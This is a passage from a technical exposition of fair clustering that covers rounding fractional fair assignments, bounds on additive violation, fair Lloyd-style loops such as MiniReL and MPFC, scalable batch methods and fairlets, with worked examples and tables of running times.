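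Bera and colleagues use this argument for their credit-card data, where the repair added at most 6% to the k-means cost, and conclude that the ordinary centres were in the "right place". The argument is a little weaker because k-means++ does not always find the ordinary optimum. A large increase in cost also does not show that the repaired clustering is far from the fair optimum. In the six-point example, the repaired clustering has a cost of 130, against 4 for the ordinary clustering, but this is only a third above the fair optimum.

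When the gap is large, it makes sense to move the centres and check whether the cost falls. In the four-point example, the repaired clusters are already right and only the centres are wrong. Moving each centre to the mean of its cluster reduces the cost from γ² + ε² to ε²/2, the optimum. With 100 copies of each point, one such move is not enough, because the three yellow points in the blue cluster shift its centre to 3γ/7. Solving fair assignment again for the new centres returns the yellow points to their own cluster, and moving the centres a second time reaches the optimum.

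## Turning split points back into whole ones

The linear program for fair assignment is quick to solve, but its optimum may split a pupil between two schools. Rounding then assigns each pupil to one school, usually by letting some groups fall slightly short of their minimum shares.

In the earlier six-point example, the red points are at 0, 1 and 2, the blue points are at 9, 10 and 11, and the centres are at 1 and 10. Each colour must make up at least 40% of each cluster. The fractional optimum has a total squared distance of 162.4. It assigns the points at 2 and 9 entirely to their farther centres and splits only the points at 1 and 10. Each split point can go to either centre, so there are four ways to make the assignment whole.

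| Split points that move to the far centre | Cluster at 1 | Cluster at 10 | Lowest share | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 red, 1 blue | 1 red, 2 blue | 33% | 130 |
| Only the point at 1 | 1 red, 1 blue | 2 red, 2 blue | 50% | 211 |
| Only the point at 10 | 2 red, 2 blue | 1 red, 1 blue | 50% | 211 |
| Both | 1 red, 2 blue | 2 red, 1 blue | 33% | 292 |

Moving neither point gives a lower objective than the fractional optimum, but each cluster then has only one point of its rarer colour, 0.2 short of the required 1.2 (40% of three). Meeting the minimum with whole points raises the objective to 211, 30% above the fractional optimum.

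### Why a few split points cause so much trouble

A linear program has an optimal solution at a corner of the region its constraints allow, and few points are split there. At a corner, the number of non-zero variables is at most the number of constraints that hold with equality. Each point has one such constraint, because its fractions must add up to 1, and needs at least one non-zero variable. A split point needs at least two, so there are at most as many split points as share constraints that hold with equality. The example has two split points and two such share constraints. Bera and colleagues used 32,561 census records with two sexes and five racial groups. With k = 10, there are 70 pairs of a group and a cluster, so at most 70 people are split.

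Placing those few people is still hard. With ten centres and 70 split people, there are far too many combinations to try, and perhaps none of them meets all the minimums. An exact solution may have to move people whom the linear program had assigned to a single centre.

Making split points whole can also raise the cost sharply. Suppose a cluster has 100 members, 33 of them women, and the minimum is 33.1%. Adding 0.15 of a woman would meet the minimum, but without splitting, a whole woman has to move. If every possible move adds the same cost per person, the whole move adds almost seven times as much to the cost as the fractional one. When the centres can also be chosen, Bercea and colleagues show that the ratio between the best whole solution and the best fractional one can grow in proportion to the number of points for k-center, and to the square of that number for k-means. A rounding method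 that meets every share exactly therefore can't guarantee a cost within a constant factor of the fractional optimum. Rounding methods usually relax the shares to keep that guarantee.

### Additive violation

Bera and colleagues measure the relaxation in people. A clustering has an additive violation of λ if, for every group g and cluster C,

$$\alpha_g\,|C| - \lambda \;\le\; |C \cap X_g| \;\le\; u_g\,|C| + \lambda$$

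The assignment with a cost of 130 has an additive violation of 0.2. The earlier cluster of 40 people, which was one woman short of its 25% minimum, has a violation of 1. Swapping one man for one woman would fix the shortfall, because the cluster's size, and therefore the number of women it needs, would stay the same.

Bercea and colleagues measure violations differently. They call a clustering essentially fair if there is a fractional fair solution whose cluster sizes and group counts in each cluster, each rounded up or down, match those of the clustering. The two definitions are easy to confuse because both papers use the term "additive violation" for small errors, but the same assignment can be off by 1 under one definition and by more than 1 under the other.

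### Rounding with a flow when groups don't overlap

If each point belongs to exactly one group, a minimum-cost flow can do the rounding. Bercea and colleagues build the flow network from the fractional solution. In the six-point example, the cluster at 1 holds 1.8 red points and 1.2 blue ones, and the cluster at 10 holds 1.2 red and 1.8 blue.

1. Each point has a node that supplies one unit of flow.
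2. Each pair of a group and a cluster has a node. Its demand is the group's fractional count in that cluster, rounded down, which is 1 for all four pairs in the example.
3. Links run from each point to its own group's node at every centre that holds part of the point. Using such a link costs the distance to the centre, or the squared distance for k-means.
4. Each cluster has a node for the points that rounding down left over. Its demand is the cluster's fractional size, rounded down, minus the demands of its pair nodes. Here that is 3 − 2 = 1. A pair node with a fractional count can pass one unit on to its cluster node.
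5. A sink takes whatever remains, and a cluster whose size is fractional can pass it one unit. Both sizes are whole here, so the sink receives nothing.

All supplies, demands and capacities are whole numbers, so some minimum-cost flow uses only whole numbers and sends each point to one centre. The fractional solution is also a flow through this network, so the whole-number flow's cost is no higher than the fractional solution's. For k-center, the radius can't grow either, because a point can only go to a centre that already held part of it.

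In the example, only the points at 1 and 10 can be assigned to more than one centre. Each cluster must end up with three points, so either both points stay or both move. The minimum-cost flow keeps both in place, at a cost of 130. The flow can't produce either of the assignments that cost 211, because they need clusters of two and four points.

The violation is how far the cluster's total lies below zero, using the earlier scores of 1 − alpha_g for each member of group g and −alpha_g for everyone else. Rounding removes less than one member of the group. With two groups, it also adds less than one outsider, so the total falls by less than (1 − alpha_g) + alpha_g = 1. This agrees with the bound of 1 that Lawless and Günlük give for two groups.

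With three or more groups, several groups other than g may round up at once. The cluster's size still grows by less than one, so these groups gain fewer than two points in total, and the violation stays below 1 + alpha_g. For example, a cluster with 1.9, 1.1 and 1.1 points from three groups meets a minimum of 46% for the largest group. Rounded to 1, 2 and 2, the cluster has five points and needs 2.3 from that group, so it is 1.3 points short.

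Song and colleagues state the bound as 2, for a very similar network in which each link has a lower and an upper limit. Their method needs one flow computation, with a worst-case running time proportional to n³k². Cheng and colleagues use the same rounding in their 2026 algorithm, and the intermediate steps of their proof give the tighter bound of 1 + alpha_g.

### Iterative rounding when groups overlap

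The flow method doesn't work when people belong to several groups. A Black woman counts towards two groups, but her node supplies only one unit of flow, which can't pass through both group nodes. Bera and colleagues instead solve a series of linear programs, each smaller than the last.

1. Solve the fair assignment program with split points allowed, and fix every point that it assigns whole.
2. Replace the share constraints by limits on counts. Each cluster's size, and each group's count in it, must lie between the fractional value rounded down and the same value rounded up.
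3. Solve this new program, using only the pairs of a point and a centre that still have a positive fraction. Fix every point that is now whole and adjust the limits.
4. Delete the limit on any count that involves at most 2(Δ + 1) split assignments, where Δ is the largest number of groups that one person belongs to.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until every point has one centre.

The procedure never gets stuck, for the same counting reason that keeps the number of split points low. Suppose N fractional variables remain. Each split point uses at least two of them, so there are at most N/2 split points. Each variable appears in at most Δ + 1 counts: the size of its cluster and one count for each of the person's groups. If every remaining count involved more than 2(Δ + 1) variables, there would be fewer than N/2 counts, and so fewer than N constraints in total. But a corner with N fractional variables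 needs at least N constraints. So some count must involve at most 2(Δ + 1) variables, and each round can either settle a variable or delete a limit.

Deleting limits causes the violation. A group's count can end up to 2Δ + 1 below its rounded-down value, and the cluster's size up to 2Δ + 1 above its rounded-up value. Bera and colleagues combine these errors into a bound of 4Δ + 3, and the cost again never exceeds the fractional optimum. With constraints on sex and race, Δ is 2 and the bound is 11. The bound does not grow with the number of people, clusters or racial groups. It is loose for small minimums, because an error in the cluster's size matters only in proportion to alpha_g. With a minimum of 8% and Δ = 2, the same errors add up to about 6.5.

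Song and colleagues compare their 2 with the 7 that the formula gives for disjoint groups. The fairer comparison is with the 3 that Bera and colleagues obtain for such groups, using an older technique for assigning jobs to machines.

### Rounding under MR-fairness

Rounding also works for MR-fair assignment once the y_gk are fixed. When groups overlap, Lawless and Günlük give each cluster one node for every possible combination of memberships in the groups it must represent. In their example, a cluster that must represent women, young people and adults gets six nodes, because a person is either a woman or not, and is young, adult or neither. Each person fits exactly one combination, so the flow works again.

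Write F for the set of sensitive features and |F| for their number. Let γ be the smaller of ⌈1/alpha⌉ and the number of groups in the feature that has the most. The violation is at most

$$\gamma^{|F|-1} + \alpha\cdot I(\gamma>2)$$

where I(γ > 2) is 1 if γ exceeds 2 and 0 otherwise. At a majority threshold of 0.51, γ is 2, so the bound is 1 for one feature, 2 for two and 4 for three. At a threshold of 0.3, with a feature that has five groups, γ is 4 and the bounds are 1.3, 4.3 and 16.3. The growth comes from the nodes, since each combination that contains a group can lose almost one person to rounding.

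Lawless and Günlük also prove a bound of k + Σ beta_g on the violation by counting split points. There are at most Σ beta_g share constraints and k limits on cluster size, so at most k + Σ beta_g points are split, and misplacing all of them violates a constraint by at most that number. Suppose k = 10 and each feature has two groups, each of which needs a majority in five clusters. The bound is then 10 + 10|F|, which is smaller than 2^(|F|−1) only when there are eight or more features.

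The iterative method also applies when the y_gk are fixed, and its bound grows only linearly with the number of features. For six features the bound is 27, compared with 32 from the formula with γ. But the iterative method can change a cluster's size by several people, while the flow keeps every cluster within its size limits and so never empties one.

| Setting | Method | Largest violation | What it depends on |
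|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping groups | Iterative rounding | 4Δ + 3 | Groups per person |
| Disjoint groups | Flow | 2 | Nothing else |
| Two disjoint groups | Flow | 1 | Nothing else |
| MR-fairness, y_gk fixed | Flow with combinations | γ^(\|F\|−1) + alpha·I(γ > 2) | Number of features, threshold, groups per feature |
| MR-fairness, y_gk fixed | Flow with combinations | k + Σ beta_g | Clusters and targets |

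### Violations in experiments

The measured violations are far below the proven bounds. Bera and colleagues ran their method with two sensitive features per dataset, which guarantees a violation of at most 11, and recorded the largest violation for any group in any cluster over all k from 2 to 10. A larger δ means looser representation bounds.

| δ | Bank | Census | Credit card |
|---|---|---|---|
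| 0.01 | 1.45 | 1.44 | 3.02 |
| 0.1 | 1.39 | 1.89 | 2.11 |
| 0.2 | 1.54 | 1.08 | 2.29 |
| 0.5 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.03 |

Ordinary k-means, by contrast, missed the bounds at δ = 0.2 by up to 773 people. The small numbers in the table make sense because few points are split. Bera and colleagues found that more than 99% of the fractional solution was already whole in every experiment, and they never had to solve more than two or three linear programs.

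A rounding error of one or two people can still noticeably change the results. For k = 4 and δ = 0.2, the fractional solution kept every group's share within a ratio of 0.8 of its overall share, but after rounding, the lowest ratio on the census data was 0.75. One missing member out of about sixteen would explain a drop of that size.

Lawless and Günlük add up the violations over all clusters and divide by the number of points. Their flow rounding stays close to 0% by this measure, while ordinary k-means reaches 20% on the voter data. But the measure is a poor guide to majorities. If five clusters are each one voter short in a dataset of 10,000, the total is 0.05%, and the group may have lost its majority in all five.

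### When one person matters

In a cluster of 1,000 with a minimum of 25%, flow rounding leaves a group with at least 249 members, or 24.9%, which is close enough for most applications. In a cluster of ten with a minimum of 30% and more than two groups, it can leave a group with two members instead of three. The guarantee from iterative rounding is useless for such a small cluster, because it allows a shortfall of at least 7 when the minimum is 3.

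If a group can fall short of its minimum by up to λ members, it can be absent from any cluster with at most λ/alpha_g members. With a minimum of 8%, the bound of λ = 11 allows this in clusters of up to 137 people, and the flow's bound of 1.08 allows it in clusters of up to 13.

Bercea and colleagues make the same point about small clusters and rare groups, then offer a reassuring example with one colour of 500 points and 50 colours of 10 points each. They argue that a cluster of 100 can lose at most one of the rare colours. The example is less reassuring for smaller clusters. In a cluster of 50, each rare colour is entitled to half a point. If the large colour gets its 25 points, only 25 remain for the 50 rare colours, so 25 of them must be absent whatever the rounding method, and the cluster still counts as essentially fair.

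Small rounding errors matter more for thresholds than for proportions, because under MR-fairness a cluster in which a group narrowly misses alpha doesn't count towards beta_g at all. The usual threshold of 0.51 gives some protection against losing a majority. With two groups, flow rounding leaves a group with more than 0.51|C| − 1 members, which is more than half if the cluster has at least 100 members. A cluster of 30 needs 16 members of the group, but rounding may leave 15, which is a tie.

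An analyst can often avoid the shortfall by setting the minimum in the linear program slightly higher than required. If every cluster has at least 1,000 members and the required minimum is 25%, setting it to 25.2% leaves at least two people to spare, so every cluster still meets 25% after flow rounding. The higher minimum slightly increases the clustering objective, and it is impossible to satisfy when the required minimum already equals the group's overall share.

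### Keeping the shares exact

The other option is to solve the integer program, which meets every minimum at the lowest possible cost (211 in the example) but has no guarantee on running time. In Bera and colleagues' tests, the CPLEX solver found no solution within an hour for 40,000 points. Their program required a whole number for every point-centre pair. With eight age bands and two sexes, whole numbers for 16 counts per cluster, one for each combination of age band and sex, would have been enough, and that program may well be much easier to solve.

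In Lawless and Günlük's experiments on 10,000 records, flow rounding was only slightly faster than the integer program once the y_gk were fixed. At that scale there is little reason to accept even a small violation.

For k-center with exact proportions, Bercea and colleagues found a fast method that meets the proportions without any violation. Suppose every cluster must contain red points in multiples of q. The method picks centres that form a tree, with neighbouring centres at most three trial radii apart. Starting from the outermost centres, it rounds each cluster's red count down to a multiple of q and passes the remaining points to the next centre towards the root. The root has no remainder, since the total is a multiple of q. Each reassigned point is within two trial radii of its old centre, which is within three of the new one, so the result is a 5-approximation, compared with a 3-approximation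 when each count may be off by one. The method then assigns the other colours in the same proportions.

No comparable method is known for k-means with general bounds. Bera and colleagues left open whether a fast algorithm could meet the shares exactly at a cost within a constant factor of the best whole assignment. Song and colleagues still listed exact rounding as an open problem in 2024.

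## Alternating between fair assignment and new centres

Repairing an ordinary clustering leaves the centres where they were, and moving them afterwards can lower the cost. In the six-point example, moving each centre to the mean of its cluster reduced the cost from 130 to 97⅓. Repeating the two steps gives a fair version of Lloyd's algorithm:

1. Choose k starting centres.
2. Solve the fair assignment problem for these centres.
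3. Move each centre to the mean of its cluster or, for k-median, to the data point with the smallest total distance to the cluster's members.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the cost stops falling.

Only step 2 differs from the ordinary algorithm. Constrained assignment is older than fair clustering. In *Constrained K-Means Clustering*, Bennett, Bradley and Demiriz (2000) found that k-means often returned empty or nearly empty clusters when the data had more than ten dimensions and there were more than twenty clusters. They required each cluster to have a minimum size in the assignment step, and in preliminary tests this version was less prone to poor local solutions.

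### Why the cost never rises and the loop ends

Step 2 can't raise the cost. The share constraints depend on which points are in each cluster, not on where the centres are, so the previous assignment still meets them, and the solver returns a different one only if it costs no more. Step 3 can't raise the cost either, for the same reason as in Lloyd's algorithm. The loop continues only while the cost falls, and there are finitely many ways to divide the points into clusters, so it must end.

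This argument requires an exact solution in step 2. Flow rounding can leave a group slightly short of its minimum, and the next round's linear program then excludes the rounded assignment. In the six-point example with a minimum of 40%, rounding gives the clusters {0, 1, 9} and {2, 10, 11}, and the rarer colour makes up only 33% of each. After the centres move, the total squared distance is 97⅓ for these clusters but 112.9 for the best fractional assignment that meets the 40% minimum. Rounding happens to restore the same two clusters, so the loop stops. On other data, the total squared distance could rise from one round to the next.

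For k-median, the argument also requires that any data point can serve as a centre. In the problem that Lawless and Günlük define, a centre must belong to its own cluster. Without share constraints this makes no difference, because a point chosen as a centre always stays in its cluster. With them, that point may have to join another cluster. Suppose four points lie at the corners of a square and the centre is a fifth point in the middle, at distance 1 from each, for a total of 4. If the middle point joins another cluster, the best centre among the remaining four has a total distance of 4.83 to the others. Their printed algorithm searches all data points for the new centre, which keeps the cost from rising but can return a centre that belongs to a different cluster.

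### What kind of optimum the loop reaches

The fair loop can stop at a poor solution for the same reason as the ordinary one. Suppose the earlier rectangle, 1 unit tall and 4 units wide, has one red and one blue point at each corner, and every cluster must be half red. If the centres start at the midpoints of the long sides, they never move, and the total squared distance is 32. Grouping the two left corners together and the two right corners together would give 2. The fair loop therefore has no approximation factor either.

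Lawless and Günlük prove that the loop reaches a local optimum, which they define as a solution that does not improve when a centre shifts slightly or a single point is reassigned. Because this definition covers only one change at a time, reassigning a point and then moving the centres may still lower the objective, as it may even in ordinary k-means.

Li, Metel and Takeda (2025), in *Modified K-means Algorithm with Local Optimality Guarantees*, show this with five points on a line at −4, −2, 0, 1.5 and 2.5. With starting centres at 0 and 2.5, Lloyd's algorithm stops at the clusters {−4, −2, 0} and {1.5, 2.5}, whose means are −2 and 2, with a sum of squared distances of 8.5. The point at 0 is equally far from both centres, so reassigning it doesn't change the sum while the centres stay fixed. But if it joins the second cluster and the centres then move to −3 and 1⅓, the sum drops to about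 5.17.

Textbooks and software manuals commonly say that k-means finds a local minimum, and researchers often cite a 1984 proof by Selim and Ismail. Li and colleagues found an error in that proof. It relies on a test for local optimality that is valid for convex functions, but the k-means cost is a concave function of the assignment.

Their remedy adds a check when the algorithm stops. A simple version looks for a point that is equally close to two centres and moves it to the other one, which always lowers the clustering objective if the centres are distinct. A stronger version tests every move of one point to another cluster, accounting for how both centres would shift. Neither check increases the asymptotic running time per round.

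The fair loop needs a similar check, because with no representation targets it is Lloyd's algorithm. A single move could violate a minimum-share requirement, so a fair version of the check would have to reject such moves. It could also test swaps between two people with the same group memberships, which leave every share unchanged.

### MiniReL and its integer program

MiniReL (minimum representation fair Lloyd's algorithm) applies this loop to MR-fairness. Lawless and Günlük published a first version in 2023 and later extended it to k-median in *Fair Minimum Representation Clustering via Integer Programming*. In its basic form, each round solves the whole fair assignment program to choose the clusters that must represent each group (y_gk) and the centre for each point (z_ik).

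Solving this program takes most of the running time, so Lawless and Günlük split it into two stages:

1. Solve the program with the y_gk still yes or no, but let points split between centres. Keep only the y_gk.
2. With the y_gk fixed, assign whole points to centres, either with an integer program or by flow rounding.

With 10,000 points, ten clusters and two groups, the first stage has only 20 yes/no variables instead of 100,020. The second stage has none of the big-M terms that slow the solver down.

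Fixing the y_gk before assigning whole points can miss the best assignment, because the values that are best when points can be split between clusters may not be best when each point must stay whole. Some choices may leave no feasible assignment of whole points. Choosing new y_gk in each round also weakens the argument that the objective never increases, since the new values may rule out the previous round's assignment.

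Lawless and Günlük found that the first stage's answer rarely changed between rounds. Their next shortcut, pre-fixing, sets the y_gk once at the start and keeps them. This saves time and gives every round the same constraints, which restores the cost guarantee if the second stage is exact.

Pre-fixing does not exclude the best clustering when each person belongs to one group and the threshold is above one half. The numbering of clusters is arbitrary, so the clusters of any MR-fair solution can be renumbered to match the fixed choice. But the loop starts from particular centres, so if the fixed choice requires a majority of women in a cluster far from where most women are, the loop may settle at a worse solution than it would have reached with another choice. With overlapping groups or lower thresholds, pre-fixing can exclude the optimum.

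### A small program for choosing the clusters

The y_gk can also come from a much smaller program that involves no assignment of points. It needs an estimate, m_gk, of how much it would cost to make group g alpha-represented in cluster k. The first step is to count the extra members q that the group needs there, which is the smallest whole number with

$$|C_k \cap X_g| + q \;\ge\; \alpha\,(|C_k| + q)$$

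The estimate then assumes that the q members of the group who can join most cheaply do so:

$$m_{gk} = \min_{X}\ \sum_{x \in X} \big( D(x,c_k) - D(x,c_{(x)}) \big)$$

Here X ranges over all sets of q members of group g outside cluster k, D is the distance (squared for k-means), and c_(x) is the centre nearest to x.

For example, suppose 200 people, 68 of them women, form three clusters, and women must have a 51% majority in one of them.

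| Cluster | Members | Women | Extra women needed | Added cost per woman | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 30 | 43 | – | not possible |
| 2 | 60 | 28 | 6 | 10 | 60 |
| 3 | 40 | 10 | 22 | 2 | 44 |

Cluster 3 has the lowest estimate, although cluster 2 needs far fewer extra women. Cluster 1 is ruled out because the other clusters contain only 38 women.

The estimate covers only additions, but a group's share also rises when other people leave. Women would have a majority in cluster 1 if 42 men left, and in cluster 2 if six men left. If those six could leave at an added cost of 3 each, the total for cluster 2 would be only 18, compared with 44 for cluster 3. The estimate also leaves out the effect on clusters that lose members, and it can count the same woman towards two clusters that both need her.

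Given the estimates, the program picks the cheapest valid combination:

$$\min \sum_{g,k} m_{gk}\, y_{gk}$$

A valid combination gives each group g at least beta_g clusters and gives each cluster at most ⌊1/alpha⌋ groups of the same feature, because no more than that can reach the threshold in one cluster.

Although the variables must be 0 or 1, the program can be solved in polynomial time because it is a minimum-cost flow problem, like assigning pupils to schools with fixed numbers of places. Each group sends beta_g units to the clusters, at most one to each, and each cluster has ⌊1/alpha⌋ places per feature. A whole-number optimum therefore always exists. Lawless and Günlük prove this by showing that each variable appears in exactly two constraints, one for its group and one for its cluster, which ensures that every corner of the linear relaxation has whole-number coordinates.

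The size of the program depends on the numbers of groups and clusters, not on the number of people. In the 2023 tests, it always took less than a second. Choosing the clusters this way made MiniReL up to three times faster than choosing them at random, because the loop needed fewer rounds. Two simpler estimates, based only on how far each group's share was from the threshold, gave running times within about 0.1% of each other and of the distance-based estimate.

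### Starting from ordinary k-means

MiniReL takes its starting centres from a completed run of Lloyd's algorithm. Ordinary rounds take less computation than rounds with fair assignment, so it makes sense to use the fair rounds only to move from an unfair local optimum to a fair one. In Lawless and Günlük's tests, on samples of up to 2,000 points with ten random seeds, this was much faster than starting from random points or k-means++ centres, even counting the time for the ordinary run. Running Lloyd's algorithm 100 times and keeping the best result took slightly longer overall than running it once.

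The first fair round after such a start is the repair that Bera and colleagues proposed. If every assignment is exact, the loop therefore never ends at a higher cost than the repair of the same centres, and it sometimes ends at a much lower one. In the earlier example with 100 red points at 0 and 100 blue points at 2, where each cluster must be half red, the repair has a cost of 400. Any half-red cluster has its mean at 1, so the first move of the centres reduces the cost to the optimal 200.

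### What each shortcut saves

Lawless and Günlük compared five versions of MiniReL on samples of 10,000 records, with k from 2 to 14. The simplest solved the full program in every round, and each of the others added one more shortcut.

- The two-stage split reduced the running time by up to 20%. The largest saving was on Adult, the census dataset, when both gender and marital status were sensitive features.
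- Flow rounding in the second stage saved a little more.
- Pre-fixing with the first-stage integer program saved more again on most datasets. The exception was the credit-card data, where the loop needed only 1.2 rounds of integer programming on average, so there was little left to save.
- Replacing that integer program with the small program saved a further 30% on Adult. It raised the clustering cost by less than 1% on most datasets, but by 7 percentage points on the voter data.

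The last result suggests that the small program is a poor choice when the targets are hard to meet. On the voter data, Black voters make up 8% of the records, and under parity they need a majority in about half of the clusters. Many people have to change clusters, and the estimate ignores how those moves affect one another. On such data the more careful first stage is probably worth the extra time.

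These savings are much smaller than those in the 2023 version, where pre-fixing was up to 400 times faster than the full program. The 2023 figure was the largest speed-up in any single test, and that version's main experiments used complete datasets of 30,000 to 49,000 records. The later figures are averages on smaller samples and are the better guide to a typical run.

### MiniReL's running times

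The fastest version of MiniReL, which uses the small program and flow rounding, took between a few seconds and a few minutes on 10,000 records. The table shows the range of average times in seconds over k from 2 to 14 for k-means under parity, on a quad-core computer with 16 GB of memory.

| Data | Sensitive feature | Ordinary k-means | MiniReL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Gender | 2.5–4.5 | 4–16 |
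| Adult | Gender and marital status | 2.8–6.4 | 4–72 |
| Credit card | Gender | 0.7–3.3 | 4–8 |
| Brunswick County voters | Race | 0.6–2.9 | 29–198 |

On the Adult data with gender alone, ordinary k-means averaged 3.4 seconds. Lawless and Günlük report a mean of 13.3 seconds for MiniReL, but the rows in their table average 11.7. Their mean for the voter data doesn't match the rows either, so the ranges are more reliable.

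The voter data have only two features, latitude and longitude, so the long running times come from the fairness targets rather than the size of the data. Running times vary a lot between random starts; with k = 8, the average was 153 seconds and the standard deviation 119. Lawless and Günlük found that running time increases with both k and the threshold. Requiring every cluster to have at least 80% of an equal share raised the range for Adult with gender alone to 9–42 seconds.

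The number of records affects running time less than the targets do. The 2023 version, which used pre-fixing and solved each assignment with an integer program, took 13 to 23 seconds on all 48,842 Adult records. For k-median, memory is the tighter limit because the algorithm stores the distance between every pair of points, which is 100 million numbers for 10,000 records and nearly 2.4 billion for the whole of Adult. On the samples, the k-median version took 7 to 9 seconds for Adult and 15 to 39 seconds for the voters.

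### An exact program in every round

Mantuano and colleagues use the same loop when every cluster must meet a target balance. They chose it because solving for the centres and the assignment together is impractical for real data. An exact solver took nearly eight minutes to prove a solution optimal for 21 points and five clusters. On another set of 21 points, with four clusters, it did not finish within an hour.

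Their first method, mathematical programming-based fair clustering (MPFC), solves the assignment as an integer program in every round, and the argument that the cost never rises applies to it in full. The program enforces the target balance exactly, so MPFC fails only when no solution exists for the chosen k and tolerance or when the solver runs out of time. MPFC also accepts several sensitive features, limits on cluster size, and rules that two people must or must not share a cluster. On the 21-point datasets, the best of 100 runs matched the optimum in all six cases where the exact solvers had proven one.

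MPFC begins with k-means++ centres and no warm start, so every round requires a large integer program. It stops when a round improves the objective by less than 0.1%, which may be slightly before the loop would converge. Lawless and Günlük's experiments suggest that starting from a finished k-means run would shorten the loop.

The program could also use fewer whole-number variables. MPFC requires one for every pair of a person and a centre, but requiring whole numbers only for the group counts in each cluster would be enough. This change might raise MPFC's limit of about 100,000 points.

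### Placing one group at a time

The second method, multi-stage minimum-cost flow-based fair clustering (MS-FlowFC), needs no integer program. It works for a single sensitive feature and places the groups from largest to smallest.

1. Send each member of the largest group to the nearest centre. If a centre receives nobody, choose a new position for it with k-means++ and start again.
2. For the next group, work out how many members each cluster must and may receive, given the people already there.
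3. Assign the group with a minimum-cost flow that respects these limits.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the remaining groups.

With a target balance of b, the next group needs at least b times the count of every group already in the cluster, and at most that count divided by b. Suppose b is 0.5 and the first group puts 70 people in one cluster and 30 in the other. The second group, with 80 members, must then put between 35 and 140 in the first cluster and between 15 and 60 in the second. If the flow sends 60 and 20, the third group must satisfy the limits from both earlier groups:

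| Cluster | Limits from group 1 | Limits from group 2 | Limits for group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (70 and 60 people) | 35–140 | 30–120 | 35–120 |
| Second (30 and 20 people) | 15–60 | 10–40 | 15–40 |

Rounding can make these limits impossible to meet. Suppose the first group has 100 people, split 71 and 29 between two clusters, and the second group has 50. The lower limits for the second group are 35.5 and 14.5, which round up to 36 and 15. That requires 51 people, one more than the group has. The method then lowers the limit by one in the cluster where this harms the balance least. The balance would fall to 35/71, or 0.493, in the first cluster and to 14/29, or 0.483, in the second, so the method lowers the first cluster's limit.

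MS-FlowFC can miss its target in this way. The violations are negligible when the clusters are large, and the method reached the target in all the reported tests on the bank and census data. But it has no guarantee comparable to flow rounding's bounds on the size of a violation, and missing the target by one or two people matters in a small cluster.

A larger weakness is that the first group is assigned to centres without regard to the other groups, so the assignment is generally not the lowest-cost one for the current centres. The cost can therefore rise between rounds, and the first step can even discard a good clustering. In the six-point example, the best fair clustering has centres at 3⅓ and 7⅔. All three red points are closer to 3⅓, so if red is assigned first, the other centre gets no points and has to move. The run ends if a round raises the cost, because the stopping rule requires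 an improvement.

The example is extreme because the colours are completely separate. On the bank data, where married and single customers overlap much more, MS-FlowFC's costs were within 4% of MPFC's.

### Assigning batches instead of people

Scalable mathematical programming-based fair clustering (S-MPFC), the third method, first shrinks the data. Ordinary k-means divides the points into r batches (r = 100 in the large tests), and the method treats each batch as a single point at its mean. It also records how many members of each group the batch contains. The loop then runs on the batches, and each original point joins its batch's cluster.

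The share constraints use each batch's group counts, so a clustering of batches that meets the target also meets it for the people. A batch can contain any mixture of groups, but it has to move as a whole. With 2,458,285 census records and 100 batches, the average batch has nearly 25,000 people, so the solver can adjust a cluster's shares only by moving about that many people at a time.

This caused problems with sensor readings from a water treatment plant, where the two groups were normal operation and cyber attack. Only 54,584 of the 944,882 readings came from attacks, so the balance of the data was 0.061. With a target of 0.06 and k = 10 or 15, few batches contained any attack readings, and in some runs the solver spent a long time looking for a valid assignment. Each cluster needs at least one batch with attack readings, so no valid assignment exists if fewer than k batches contain them.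 Mantuano and colleagues recommend using more batches in such cases.

The cost may also rise in S-MPFC, because the centres are means weighted by batch size but the assignment step weights all batches equally. Suppose the program can meet the target by moving either a batch of 1,000 people, which raises that batch's squared distance to its centre by 4, or a batch of ten, which raises its squared distance by 5. The program moves the larger batch, which adds about 4,000 to the cost summed over people instead of about 50. Multiplying each batch's cost by its size would correct this and keep the program linear.

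### Running times up to 2.5 million points

The table gives the average time in seconds for a single run on a ten-core workstation. The ranges cover three different fairness targets.

| Method | Points | k = 2 | k = 10 | k = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPFC | 40,004 | 20–21 | 278–363 | 330–452 |
| MS-FlowFC | 40,004 | 1.8 | 3.7–6.0 | 3.9–5.9 |
| MS-FlowFC | 2,458,285 | 84–90 | 450–458 | 522–739 |
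| S-MPFC | 2,458,285 | 1.9 | 2.3–2.8 | 2.4–3.4 |

On the census data, a run of S-MPFC took on average 99.7% less time than a run of a widely used method based on fairlets, small groups of points that are already balanced. S-MPFC spends most of its time making the batches, which it does only once, so 100 runs took 15 to 166 seconds in total. MS-FlowFC reached the one-hour limit before completing 100 runs, and with k = 15 it completed only five to seven.

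More runs can give a better result because each may stop at a different local optimum and the analyst keeps the best. But on the census data, MS-FlowFC found clusterings with a lower objective value in a few runs than S-MPFC did in 100, for every k and target balance. At k = 15 and a target balance of 0.9, the objective value of S-MPFC's best clustering was 18% higher. Repeated runs can't recover the detail lost by using only 100 batches, so an analyst with time to spare should increase the number of batches before the number of runs.

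## Fairlets, summaries and relaxations, and how close to optimal they come

S-MPFC clusters batches that contain any mixture of groups, so it must still solve a program in each round to enforce the shares. A fairlet is a small set of points that already meets the required ratio, such as one red and one blue point when every cluster must be half red. By the merging property, clusters made of whole fairlets also meet the ratio, so an ordinary clustering algorithm can group the fairlets without enforcing the ratio itself.

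### Fairlets

Chierichetti and colleagues introduced the method for two groups:

1. Divide the points into fairlets at a low total cost.
2. Replace each fairlet by one representative, with a weight equal to the fairlet's size.
3. Run ordinary k-center or k-median on the representatives.
4. Send every point to the centre that its fairlet's representative received.

When the two groups have the same size and every cluster must be exactly half red, step 1 pairs each red point with a blue one so that the total distance within pairs is as small as possible. This is a matching problem, which fast algorithms solve exactly. The total is at most the cost of the fair optimum, because the red and blue points in each optimal cluster can be paired with each other, and two points are never further apart than the sum of their distances to a shared centre.

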